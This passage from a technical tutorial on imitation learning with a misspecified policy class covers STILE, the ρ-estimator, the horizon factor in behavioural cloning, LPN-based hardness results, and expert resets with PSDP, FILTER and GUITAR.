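min over π in Π of max over f in F of [average of f under d^π − average of f over the demonstrations].

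For the robot beside the ditch, Π contains the wobbling policy and the inside policy, so there are only two witness functions. One is +1 on everything the wobbling policy does and −1 on everything the inside policy does, and the other is its negative. The expert always goes straight along the edge, which the wobbling policy does too, so the averages over the demonstrations are 1 and −1. The averages under the wobbling policy are the same, so its score is 0. Under the inside policy they are −1 and 1, so its score is 2. STILE therefore returns the wobbling policy, as cloning did, although the inside policy earns more.

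The wobbling policy scores 0, even though its L1 distance from the expert is about 0.37, because F contains no function that separates the two. The score alone cannot show how good a policy is, but it can show whether another policy in Π fits the demonstrations better.

### Where the factor 3 comes from

Let Δ be the L1 distance from the expert to the nearest policy in Π. Suppose every witness function's average over the demonstrations is within e of its true average under the expert.

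The nearest policy scores at most Δ + e, because no function with values between −1 and 1 can separate it from the expert by more than Δ. The returned policy has the lowest score, so its score is also at most Δ + e.

For the witness function of the returned policy against the nearest one, the average under the returned policy is at most Δ + e above the average over the demonstrations. The average over the demonstrations is at most Δ + e above the average under the nearest policy. The two policies are therefore at most 2Δ + 2e apart. Since the nearest policy is Δ from the expert, the returned policy is at most 3Δ + 2e from the expert.

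The error e must be small for all the witness functions at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of one function over N independent pairs is off by more than e is at most 2exp(−Ne²/2). A union bound multiplies this by the number of functions, |Π|². Comparing policies in pairs therefore only doubles the logarithm, from log|Π| to 2 log|Π|, and e shrinks like √(log|Π|/N). With 2^50 policies there are up to 2^100 witness functions, but about 14,500 pairs bring every average within 0.1 of its expected value with 90% probability. To keep the pairs independent, the learner can take one pair from a random step of each demonstration.

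Espinosa-Dice and colleagues state the guarantee for an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. For an episode of H steps, it becomes

The gap J(π_E) − J(π̂) is at most 3H · min_{π ∈ Π} ‖d^π − d^E‖ plus a term of order H · √((log|Π| + log(1/δ))/N).

The factor H turns an average over steps into a total for the episode. It allows for a reward of 1 at any single step, as in the hard family. It disappears if no step's reward exceeds 1/H, as on the robot's path. With H = 51 and the same 2^50 policies, the learner needs about 24 million independent pairs to bring the second term down to 1/4. This is many more than the 1,200 demonstrations needed for cloning when the expert is in Π, but the number is polynomial in H and log|Π|.

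### Is STILE optimal?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove only an upper bound for STILE, though they call it "statistically optimal". The factor 3 has a matching lower bound in density estimation, where a learner sees samples from an unknown distribution and looks for the closest candidate in a given class. Yatracos showed in 1985 that a factor of 3 is achievable for any finite class. Bousquet and colleagues proved that no method that must return a member of the class can guarantee a smaller factor, even if the class has only two members.

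Their result applies to imitation when an episode has one step and one state, because a policy is then a distribution over actions, and choosing the policy closest to the expert is density estimation. With enough possible actions, STILE's factor of 3 is therefore the best possible for a learner that must choose from Π.

A density estimator that may return a distribution outside the class, such as a mixture of its members, can reduce the factor to 2, and Bousquet and colleagues show that no lower factor is possible. However, their methods need more samples than the method with factor 3, which needs about log|Q|/ε² for a class of |Q| candidates and an error of ε. They left open whether a factor of 2 is possible with that many samples.

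None of this shows that the second term of STILE's guarantee is optimal, and in the realizable case it is not. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward is at most 1, the gap in value is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues bound that squared distance by 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n after n demonstrations, so the gap shrinks like 1/n, with no factor of H, while STILE's bound shrinks like 1/√N. For 2^50 policies and an accuracy of 0.01, cloning needs about 30,000 demonstrations from a deterministic expert. The same kind of argument gives about 740,000 for an expert who randomises.

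### Cloning with the ρ-estimator

STILE requires the transitions, which a learner rarely knows. Rohatgi and colleagues give a method that needs only demonstrations. It replaces the logarithmic loss in behavioural cloning with the ρ-estimator, which Baraud, Birgé and others developed for estimating distributions when no candidate is exactly right.

The logarithmic loss can fail badly in this situation. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and the state is just the step number. The expert always plays 0, except at the first step of one episode in a hundred, where it plays 1. Π contains a steady policy, which always plays 0, and a random policy, which tosses a fair coin at every step. Among 1,000 demonstrations, about ten start with a 1. The steady policy gives these ten a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, and cloning returns the random policy.

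The ρ-estimator limits how much any one demonstration can count. To compare a policy π with a rival π′ on one demonstration, the learner multiplies together the probabilities that π gives to the expert's actions at all H steps. It does the same for π′ and divides the first product by the second to get a ratio x. It then calculates

τ(x) = (1 − √x)/(1 + √x).

The score τ(x) is 0 if π and π′ explain the episode x equally well, close to 1 if π′ explains it much better, and close to −1 if π does. For each policy π, the learner finds the rival π′ that gives the highest total of τ(x) over all the demonstrations. It then returns the policy for which this highest total is lowest.

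In the example, the steady policy fits 990 demonstrations far better than the random policy does, and ten far worse. Its total against the random policy is therefore about −980, and the random policy's total against it is about 980. Every policy scores 0 against itself. The learner returns the steady policy because its highest total is 0, which is lower than the random policy's highest total of about 980. If we replaced τ(x) with −log x, the choice of rival would not affect which policy the learner returns, and the method would be ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss.

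The learner does not need to know the transition probabilities. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. This cancellation does not help STILE, because STILE has to calculate how often each policy would visit each state.

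Write D(π) for the Hellinger distance between the episodes of π and those of the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

D(π̂)² ≤ c · [min over π in Π of D(π)² + log(|Π|/δ)/n],

where n is the number of demonstrations and c is a constant that does not depend on H, Π or the environment. With the logarithmic loss, the corresponding factor can grow in proportion to H.

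It matters that the ratio x covers the whole episode. Rohatgi and colleagues show that methods that set the policy's behaviour one step at a time, including those that minimise a separate loss for each step, can lose a factor of order H even if they know the expert's policy exactly. In their example, however, the squared distance from the expert to the nearest policy is only 2^−H, so the result shows that these methods cannot avoid the factor in general, but not that it causes a large error when the misspecification is substantial.

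Li expresses the guarantee for the ρ-estimator in terms of value:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ c′ · [min over π in Π of D(π) + √(log(|Π|/δ)/n)],

where c′ is another constant. The guarantee that the lower bound rules out has the smallest gap in value on the right-hand side. Here, the smallest Hellinger distance takes its place, and that can be much larger. The steady policy differs from the expert in one episode out of a hundred, so it can lose at most 0.01 under any reward with a total between 0 and 1. But its Hellinger distance from the expert is about 0.1, and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. A guarantee based on total variation, like that of a Scheffé tournament over whole episodes, would start from 0.01 instead.

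### Matching the expert on the hard family

We apply both methods to the hard family that Jia and colleagues constructed. We use the leftward expert, who plays 0 whenever two actions are tied, and set H = 4 and b = 101, with eight of the 16 labels equal to 0. The table gives L1 distances between averaged occupancy measures, as in STILE.

| Policy | First step at which it leaves the expert's path | Distance from the expert | Value |
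|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | None; it plays some labels wrongly at step 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 001 | Step 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 010 and 011 | Step 2 | 5/4 | 1/2 |
| 110 and 111 | Step 1 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| 100 | Step 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 101 | Step 1 | 2 | 1 |

Policy 000 disagrees with the expert in only half of the labelled states, so their L1 distance is 1 at the last step and 1/4 averaged over the four steps.

The only policy with value 1 is 101, and its distance from the expert is 2, the largest possible. It turns right at the first step and from then on never visits a state that the expert visits. The distance is so large because the expert goes left, although it could turn right without losing anything.

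STILE returns policy 000 even after a single demonstration, if it uses all the state-action pairs in that demonstration, and more demonstrations do not change the choice. Policy 000 has value 1/2, although Π contains a policy with value 1.

For longer episodes, the match looks better but the result does not improve. The policy that always plays 0 is at an averaged distance of about 1/H from the expert. With H = 51, this is about 0.02, and the policy agrees with the expert on 99% of the steps. But the first term of STILE's guarantee multiplies the distance by 3H, which gives

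3H × 1/H = 3.

Every policy's value is between 0 and 1, so this bound does not constrain the policy's value. A tighter analysis would not make it useful. Rewards between 0 and 1 require only half the L1 distance, which lowers the bound to 1.5. Even without the factor 3, it would still be 1/2, exactly what the policy loses.

The ρ-estimator makes the same choice once the data include a demonstration that ends in a state with label 0. Policy 000 could have produced half of the expert's episodes, and no other policy in Π could have produced any. The squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 1 for policy 000 and 2 for the rest. The guarantee again allows a loss at least as large as the whole range of values, unless the constant c′ is below 1.

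These methods do much better if the nearest policy is close to the expert. If only 2% of the labels were 1, the policy that always plays 0 would have a value of 0.98, and the first term of STILE's guarantee would be 0.12. The methods also do well with the direct expert. If that expert plays 0 in the dead end, policy 101 is at distance 0 from it, and STILE returns this policy after one demonstration.

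### Different targets and different access

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present STILE alongside the lower bound and conclude that imitation under misspecification can be statistically efficient but not computationally efficient without further structure. They call an algorithm computationally efficient if its number of interactions with the environment is polynomial in the horizon. The task in the lower bound requires a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the expert's. On the hard family, STILE returns a policy that falls short by 1/2, so it does not solve this task even slowly.

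The learners also have different information. In the lower bound, the learner must use queries to find the special leaf s_b, but it observes rewards and can query the expert's Q-values. STILE gets neither, but it is given the transitions, which include which leaf leads to the dead end. For b = 101, this identifies the special leaf as 10 and leaves only the last bit of b unknown. A learner that was also given the rewards could compute the best policy without any queries. The location of s_b doesn't help STILE, because the expert never goes there.

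Some results guarantee a value close to the expert's when Π does not contain the expert, but they rely on additional structure. The algorithm in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gets arbitrarily close to the expert's performance in MDPs where every policy's Q-values are linear in features the learner knows. Like the linear methods for recovering rewards, it does not help with the hard family.

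STILE and the ρ-estimator are both impractical for large policy classes. Even with unlimited computing power, STILE would return policy 000 for the leftward expert, because that policy has the lowest score. Another algorithm with the same kind of information could not do much better, unless it had exponentially many demonstrations.

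## Query counts and running time

STILE and the ρ-estimator need few demonstrations and never act in the environment, but they compare policies in pairs. With 2^50 policies there are about 2^100 ordered pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would take some 40 trillion years. To compare such methods with the lower bound, we have to count the expert's help, interactions with the environment, and computing time separately.

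The table shows what each method uses when Π is a finite class of C policies with no structure that would speed up the computation.

| Method | Expert's help | Interactions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with the logarithmic loss | Order log C demonstrations, if Π contains the expert | None | Scoring C policies |
| AggreVaTe | Value queries in order H² log C rounds, if Π contains the expert | One episode per round | Updating C weights in every round |
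| STILE | Demonstrations polynomial in H and log C | None, but it needs the transition probabilities | Comparing order C² pairs |
| The ρ-estimator | Order log C demonstrations | None | Comparing order C² pairs |
| Searching the hard family with a simulator | None | Order C calls | Order C steps |

### What "computational" means in the lower bound

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure computational efficiency by the number of interactions, so their claim that no computationally efficient algorithm exists without further assumptions is about queries. It also implies a lower bound on running time, because every query takes at least one step of computing. But an algorithm that makes few queries can still take a long time to run. STILE makes no interactions, so it would count as computationally efficient under this definition, yet Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call it inefficient because it has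 to compare every pair of policies. They therefore use "efficient" to describe both query counts and running time.

The counting proof makes the result more certain than most lower bounds on running time, because it needs no unproved assumption. Proofs that a problem takes a long time to compute nearly always rest on one, such as P ≠ NP, because it is very hard to rule out a fast algorithm that nobody has thought of. The counting proof avoids this difficulty because even an infinitely fast computer would lack the information it needs until the learner queries the special leaf s_b.

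### When the learner knows the transitions

The lower bound assumes that the learner has to discover the transitions. If the learner is given them as a table, it can look up which leaf leads to the dead end and so find s_b without any interaction. One value query at s_b then reveals the last bit of b, so the number of queries falls from order C to one.

The learner still has to find the right entry. With H = 51 there are 2^49 leaves. Trying them all in a simulator at a thousand calls a second would take almost 18,000 years. Reading them all from a table at a billion entries a second would take about six and a half days, but the number of steps is still exponential in H. If the entries are in no helpful order, the counting argument applies again, with look-ups in place of simulator calls.

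Unlike the query bound, this bound on time depends on the format of the data. If the table also had an index by next state, the learner could look up "dead end" and get s_b at once. Even reading every entry is efficient relative to the size of the table, since it takes linear time, and is slow only relative to H.

The transitions could also be given as a short program, such as a Boolean circuit that takes the 49 bits naming a leaf and outputs 1 if the leaf leads to the dead end. If the circuit compares its input with a stored string, anyone can read the string from the circuit. But in other circuits, the one accepted input may not be obvious. Finding it is then a satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and a claim that it takes a long time would need a complexity assumption.

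On the hard family, one demonstration from the leftward expert is enough to find the closest policy in Π, so none of this makes it slow to match the expert's behaviour there. We need a different construction to show that matching can be slow.

### How cloning's error grows with the horizon

Rohatgi and colleagues study the running time of learning to approximate the expert's distribution of episodes from demonstrations alone. The ρ-estimator can do this with a constant-factor loss, but it is slow. Cloning with the logarithmic loss is often fast, but its error can grow with the horizon when Π does not contain the expert.

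For example, suppose 99% of episodes are ordinary and 1% are unusual, and the state shows which kind it is and records all past actions. The expert always plays 0 in ordinary episodes and 1 in unusual ones. Π contains two policies:

- The narrow policy copies the expert perfectly in ordinary episodes. In unusual ones, it plays the expert's action with probability only 0.01 at each step.
- The careless policy copies the expert perfectly in unusual episodes. In ordinary ones, it slips with probability 0.04 at each step.

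The narrow policy's average loss per episode is 0.01 × H × log 100, or about 0.046H. The careless policy's is 0.99 × H × (−log 0.96), or about 0.040H. With enough demonstrations, cloning therefore returns the careless policy at any horizon. Suppose an episode earns a reward of 1 if every action matches the expert's, and 0 otherwise.

| Steps in an episode | Value of the narrow policy | Value of the careless policy |
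|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The logarithmic loss penalizes the narrow policy at all H steps of an unusual episode, although the first wrong action has already ruined the episode. The careless policy's small errors add little to the loss at each step, but over 50 steps they ruin most episodes.

The general bound uses a number W, the largest ratio between the probability that the expert gives to an action and the probability that a policy in Π gives to it. In the example, W = 100. With D(π) again standing for the Hellinger distance from the expert and n for the number of demonstrations, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy π̂ satisfies

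D(π̂)² ≤ c · [(log(|Π|/δ) + log W · log(1/δ))/n + (H log W/δ) · min over π in Π of D(π)²],

where c is a constant. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. They also showed that the factor H log W is unavoidable for this loss, even with unlimited data.

The 1/δ in the second term comes from unlucky samples. With H = 50 and W = 100, H log W is about 230. If the best policy in Π fails badly in one episode out of 2,300, a set of 230 demonstrations has about a 10% chance of including such an episode. That episode can add as much as 230 to the policy's total loss, enough to make cloning reject the policy.

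Rohatgi and colleagues remove this problem with a form of cross-validation. The learner splits the demonstrations into 2 log(2/δ) parts, clones a separate policy on each part in the first half, and uses the ρ-estimator on the remaining data to choose among these policies. With δ = 0.05, there are about four policies, so comparing them in pairs takes hardly any time.

A second change removes W. If the learner can see the probabilities the expert gave to its actions, it can mix a little of the expert's probability into every policy before computing the loss, which limits how much any single action can add to the loss. These probabilities are available when a developer distils a large language model into a smaller one. Neither change removes the factor H.

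### A barrier for step-by-step losses

The factor H is hard to avoid for any method that minimises a separate loss at each step. Rohatgi and colleagues model such methods as a learner that fixes its behaviour one step at a time, in order. When it chooses its behaviour at step h, it is given the expert's exact behaviour up to and including that step, but not after it. It cannot revise earlier choices, and it must return a policy in Π.

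In the construction, the expert has a secret string of H bits, and one more bit becomes visible at each step. The learner must choose a complete H-bit string for every step. If a chosen string contradicts the visible bits, the policy is very different from the expert. Otherwise, its squared distance from the expert is roughly 2^−H times the number of different strings the learner has used. The best policy uses the secret string at every step, so its squared distance is 2^−H.

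Suppose H = 4 and the secret string is 1011. At step 1 the learner sees only the first bit and might choose 1000. It can keep this string at step 2, when the visible bits are 10. At step 3 they are 101, so it has to switch, perhaps to 1010, and then to 1011 at step 4. It has used three strings where one would have been enough. If the bits are random, each new bit differs from the learner's guess half the time, so the learner uses about H/2 strings on average.

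This argument also covers some interactive methods that train one step at a time. But the misspecification is so small that the errors of the learner and the best policy are both negligible. With H = 51, the squared distance is about 10^−14 for the learner and about 4 × 10^−16 for the best policy. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a stronger construction exists. For larger misspecification, the evidence that the error grows with H concerns particular losses, such as the logarithmic loss in the careless-policy example.

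### Learning parities with noise

Methods that look at whole episodes, such as the ρ-estimator, are not subject to this barrier. The remaining question is whether a faster algorithm could do as well as the ρ-estimator. Rohatgi and colleagues give a largely negative answer for autoregressive linear models, which generate a sequence one token at a time. These models score each possible next token with a weighted sum of d known features of the sequence so far, then pick a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The last layer of a language model works like this, except that the language model also learns the features.

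Learning is hard only when the expert is outside the model class. If the expert is in the class, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so gradient ascent finds the best weights in polynomial time without listing the policies.

The proof relies on a problem from cryptography called learning parities with noise (LPN). Someone secretly picks a subset S of n positions. Each example consists of n random bits and a label indicating whether the bits at the positions in S contain an odd or even number of ones. The label is wrong with some fixed probability below 1/2, such as 1/4.

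Without the noise, a computer could find S quickly by solving linear equations. With noise, a small number of examples is still enough to identify S, but every known algorithm takes much longer to find it. For n = 100 and a noise rate of 1/4, about 2,400 examples are enough to identify S with 99% probability, because the true subset agrees with about three quarters of the labels and every other subset with about half. The obvious way to find S from these examples is to test all 2^100 subsets. The fastest known algorithm still takes 2^O(n/log n) time.

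The exact assumption, the *sub-exponential hardness of decisional LPN*, is that any algorithm that can tell noisy parity labels from purely random ones needs time 2^(n^(1−o(1))) at any constant noise rate below 1/2. This is stronger than the assumption in much of cryptography, which requires only a smaller lower bound on running time.

Under this assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm for autoregressive linear models can guarantee

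D(π̂)² ≤ c · [ε + e^((log max(d, H))^(1−a)) · min over π in Π of D(π)²]

for any fixed a > 0, even with only two possible tokens. The exponential factor grows more slowly than any power of H. With a = 1/2, for example, it is about 41 when H is a million and d is no larger. A constant factor, like the one the ρ-estimator achieves, is therefore out of reach for fast algorithms, but a factor such as √H is not ruled out. The result holds even if the learner may return a policy outside Π. It also carries over to the worst-case gap in value when the learner knows only that the total reward is between 0 and 1.

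The proof turns a fast imitator into a fast algorithm for LPN, in three steps:

1. **Making demonstrations.** The expert sees n random bits and writes H tokens, each of which equals the parity of the bits in S with probability slightly above 1/2. A single token reveals almost nothing. But if H is a million and the probability is 0.5005, a majority vote over one episode is right about 84% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues show how to produce an episode of almost exactly this kind from one ordinary LPN example, without knowing S.
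2. **Checking that Π contains a close policy.** If we write the bits as +1 and −1, their parity is a product. A polynomial of degree t can equal this product whenever the sum of the bits in S is between −t and t. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum falls outside this range with probability at most 2e^(−t²/(2n)). The features are the terms of such polynomials, and some policy in Π therefore matches the expert on nearly all inputs.
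3. **Recovering the parity.** A policy close enough to the expert must also favour the correct parity. Generating several episodes for the same n bits and taking a majority vote reveals it.

The horizon H in this construction is far larger than n, so an imitator that runs in time polynomial in H would take about 2^(n^b) steps to solve LPN, for some b below 1. That contradicts the assumption above, but it would not contradict a weaker assumption that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Assuming hardness with an exponent only slightly larger than √n still gives a result, but with a smaller factor.

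The theorem does not apply if the learner sees the expert's action probabilities. It is an open problem whether imitation is easy or hard in that setting, which is the one that matters for distilling a language model whose probabilities are available.

### Buying a smaller factor

When there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that compromises between the constant factor, which appears to need too much time, and the factor H. Its factor is of order H/K, where K can be any whole number up to H. The algorithm cuts each sequence into blocks of K tokens and learns the distribution of each block as a whole, given everything before it. Within a block, it uses a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator that can be solved by gradient methods. The errors then add up across the H/K blocks.

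For any constant K, and with bounds on the sizes of the features and weights, the running time is polynomial. The number of demonstrations, however, is about

(2^(B²+K) · H/ε)^O(B²K),

up to a logarithmic factor, where B bounds the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. Suppose B = 1, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and set the hidden constant in the exponent to one. Blocks of two tokens then need about 6 × 10^11 demonstrations, and blocks of ten need about 10^83. The algorithm thus pays for its smaller factor with demonstrations as well as time, whereas the ρ-estimator needs few demonstrations and an impractical computation. For any constant K, the factor is also still of order H. It grows more slowly than H only if K grows with H, and the bound on the running time is then no longer polynomial. With K = H^(1/3) and a fixed B, for example, the factor is of order H^(2/3), but the time is exponential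 in roughly H^(2/3). Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a smaller power of H, such as √H.

### Interactive imitation and exploration

Some computational problems remain even when the learner can query the expert. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) study interactive methods like DAgger. They measure regret, which is how much worse the learner's policies do over all rounds than the best single policy in Π would have done on the same states. They prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the learner must choose a policy from Π in each round.

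A small example shows how this can happen. At a junction, the expert goes straight on. Π contains two policies, one that takes the left road and one that takes the right. Each makes a mistake on its own road but would act correctly on the other's. The learner makes one mistake on the road per round whichever policy it picks, so it makes 100 such mistakes in 100 rounds. Exactly one of the two policies makes a mistake at each road state visited, so their mistakes on those states add up to 100. One of them therefore makes at most 50, and the regret is at least 50.

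The learner can avoid this by drawing a policy at random before every action, as AggreVaTe does. Half the time, it then reaches a road and uses the policy that acts correctly there. Li and Zhang developed algorithms that use such mixtures and are efficient if the learner has an oracle that finds the best policy in Π for any set of labelled examples. The algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² expert labels to reduce the regret per round to ε. The oracle may be slow, so this kind of efficiency is weaker than polynomial running time.

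When Π lacks the expert, there may be no single policy that suits the states from all the rounds, so it would be better still to compete with the best policy for each round separately. Li and Zhang show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no algorithm that is efficient in this sense can do so with their mixtures.

Exploration can also take a long time to compute even when it needs few episodes. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study block MDPs, in which the learner sees rich observations, such as images, that each belong to one of a small number of hidden states. The learner has a class of functions that includes the correct map from observations to hidden states. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the size of that class, so there is no exponential lower bound on queries.

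For any constant k, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploring all the hidden states takes longer than regression by a factor of at least (HAS log|Φ|)^k, where S is the number of hidden states and |Φ| is the size of the class. Regression here means predicting a number from an image, using only data that some policy in the family could produce. The result assumes that the time needed to solve a version of LPN, in which labels are correct with probability only 1/2 + δ, grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

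This result is about exploring without a reward. Golowich and colleagues proved that when the learner has a reward, even a regression oracle does not make efficient learning possible in general. The policy update in IRL uses a reward, so it can be slow even when it needs few interactions and the learner's class is well specified.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and recent cryptography

A new algorithm could refute the assumptions behind these running-time results, as happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 2026. ETH held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses each contain three variables or their negations, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month.

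LPN hardness is a separate assumption, and the refutation does not contradict it. A learner could write an LPN problem as a formula and run the new algorithm on it, but a direct encoding takes on the order of n² variables because it must represent the parity of up to n bits for each of at least n examples. An algorithm that is subexponential in n² can still be slower than trying all 2^n subsets.

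Even a better encoding might not be enough. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) applies the theorem behind the refutation to a relative of LPN that uses larger numbers instead of bits, and the exponent shrinks only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. The same saving for LPN would give a running time of about 2^(n/√log n), which is slower than the best known algorithm and compatible with the assumption. An algorithm would have to run in something like 2^(n^0.99) time to refute the assumption.

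Smart's basic attack also requires the errors to lie in a known interval covering only part of the possible range, but a label in LPN has only two possible values, and an error can flip it from one to the other. The lattice results Anthropic shared in November 2026 do not apply to LPN either. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the main result is a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure, and Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system.

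The refutation of ETH affects the hard family when the learner gets the transitions as a disguised circuit. If the number of gates grows only in proportion to H, the learner can rewrite the search for s_b as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size and solve it in 2^o(H) time, although at any realistic size this is still exhaustive search. A learner that has to discover the transitions by querying still needs on the order of C queries, and would even if P equalled NP.

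## Policy completeness and resets to expert states

Faster computing cannot overcome the lower bound, so the learner needs either extra information or a more helpful policy class. Demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, and copying uses this information only indirectly. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues proposed starting the learner's training episodes in those states instead of always at the beginning of the task.

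A reset starts an episode in a chosen state. It requires a simulator that the learner can put into any state. Swamy and colleagues call this requirement the main practical limitation of their approach, since a physical robot usually cannot be placed halfway through a jump.

### From global to local search

In the 30-step binary tree with one rewarded leaf, a learner that starts at the root may have to try a billion paths. Suppose the expert's path leads to the reward, and the learner can start anywhere along it. It first starts at the expert's last state, one step from the leaves, and tries both actions. One of them earns the reward. In each later round, it starts one step earlier, tries both actions, and finishes each attempt with the actions it has already learned. After 30 rounds it knows the whole path, having run 60 episodes with 930 steps in total.

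At each stage the learner makes one new decision and already has a policy for the later steps, so it never has to find a distant reward. The search is local because the learner looks for improvements only around the states in the reset distribution.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the saving holds in general when Π contains the expert. Instead of the A^H interactions that the standard loop can need, their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) works backwards through the H steps and needs at most on the order of

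log(|Π||R|/δ) · H³A²/ε²

interactions for each step, where ε is the error allowed in that step's decision. The bound is polynomial, but it can be far larger than the 60 episodes in the example. To guarantee half of the tree's reward, ε has to be below 1/(2H²), and the total then grows like H⁹.

Resets alone cannot overcome the lower bound, because the learner in that theorem can already query a simulator in any state. A guarantee for a policy class Π that does not contain the expert therefore has to make some further assumption about Π.

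### Policy Search by Dynamic Programming

Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell and others introduced in 2003, is the standard algorithm for this kind of search. It needs a reward function, a policy class and a reset distribution for each step of the episode. It works as follows:

1. Start episodes at step H, in states drawn from the reset distribution. Find the policy in Π that earns the most reward in that one step, and call it π_H.
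2. Start episodes at step H − 1. Find the policy in Π that earns the most over the last two steps if π_H takes over for the final one. Call it π_(H−1).
3. Continue back to step 1, always leaving the later policies fixed.
4. Return the sequence π_1, ..., π_H, which uses a different policy from Π at each step.

To compare the policies at one step, the learner can take a random action there and then follow the policies it has already chosen. Importance sampling works as it did for whole episodes, but the weight is A instead of A^H because only one action is random. The number of episodes needed again grows with log|Π|.

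In the example of the robot beside the ditch, Π contains the wobbling policy and the inside policy. The expert visits only the edge, so every episode starts there. At step three, the wobbling policy earns 0.3 on average and the inside policy earns 1/3, so PSDP chooses the inside policy. At step two, with the inside policy taking over afterwards, the totals are 0.6 and 2/3. At step one, they are 0.9 and 1. PSDP chooses the inside policy at every step and matches the expert's value, whereas cloning chose the wobbling policy from the same expert states. Although no episode started on the inner side of the path, the learner still observed how its later policies performed there.

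Swamy and colleagues give another example of why this matters. A learner moves through a grid with three rows and has to stay in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes moves down, and its later policies go straight. A cloned policy for the first step would still go straight, because the expert did. A learner that works backwards learns to move up first, so that moving down at the second step only returns it to the middle row.

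### FILTER

A learner trained only from expert states can have a low average error in training and still lose much of its reward. Suppose it makes no mistakes at steps 2 to 50 when it starts on the expert's path, but has a 50% chance of falling off a cliff at step 1. Its error rate averaged over the 50 steps is 1%, yet it loses half its reward on average. Swamy and colleagues proved that, over H steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, an average training error of ε can lead to a loss of order εH², the same quadratic growth as in cloning, and that their analysis cannot be improved in this respect.

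They therefore proposed FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), which starts some or all episodes in expert states and any others at the true beginning. They tested it on simulated locomotion tasks and two large mazes in which a four-legged "ant" has to reach a goal. On the locomotion tasks, every learner had 25 demonstrations, and random actions sometimes replaced the learner's own. Over ten runs per task, FILTER found good policies considerably faster in four of five environments than moment matching, the same kind of IRL without expert resets. Starting half the episodes in expert states worked best for locomotion, while starting all of them there worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

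If resets are impossible, a learner can still train on the expert's states. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes adding expert samples to the stored experience that the RL algorithm learns from. On four simulated control tasks, this method reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million environment steps, averaged over five seeds, and learned much faster than the same algorithm without those samples.

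### GUITAR

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extended expert resets to policy classes that lack the expert. Their algorithm, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), alternates between two updates, like the IRL loop described earlier:

- **Reward update.** The learner uses online mirror descent, which limits how far the reward can move in one round. This is a no-regret method, meaning that over many rounds the chosen rewards expose almost as large an average gap as the best single reward in R would have done.
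- **Policy update.** The learner runs PSDP on the current reward, starting episodes from a chosen reset distribution. This can be the expert's states or a mixture of those and other data.

PSDP may not find the best policy for the current reward. In an early round, for instance, the reward might favour some part of the environment that the expert never visits, and resets to expert states would not lead the learner there. But the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each round's reward. If it does that in every round, the no-regret property ensures that it does nearly as well as the expert on average under the true reward, provided that R contains that reward.

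### Policy completeness

Local search can succeed only if Π contains the improvements it looks for. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual condition for a known reward. A class Π is policy complete if, for every policy π in Π and every step, Π contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the agent follows π afterwards. If this holds and the reset distribution covers the relevant states well, PSDP comes within ε of the optimal value with a polynomial number of samples. Li also studies how PSDP can fail when Π contains an optimal policy but is not policy complete.

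In IRL the reward changes from round to round, and completeness may hold only approximately. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore measure how far a class is from being complete. They use the advantage of an action,

A_r^π(s, a) = Q_r^π(s, a) − V_r^π(s),

which is how much more reward the learner gets under r by taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The completeness error for one policy and one reward is

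error(π, r) = average of [max over a of A_r^π(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of [average of A_r^π(s, π′(s))],

where both averages are over the states s that the expert visits. The first term allows the learner to choose the best action separately in every state. The second requires it to use a single policy from Π. The difference is the improvement that the learner misses because Π is too rigid.

The reward-agnostic policy completeness error is the worst case over policies and rewards:

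ε_Π = max over π in Π and r in R of error(π, r).

(Strictly, the maximum should also cover the sequences of policies that PSDP returns.)

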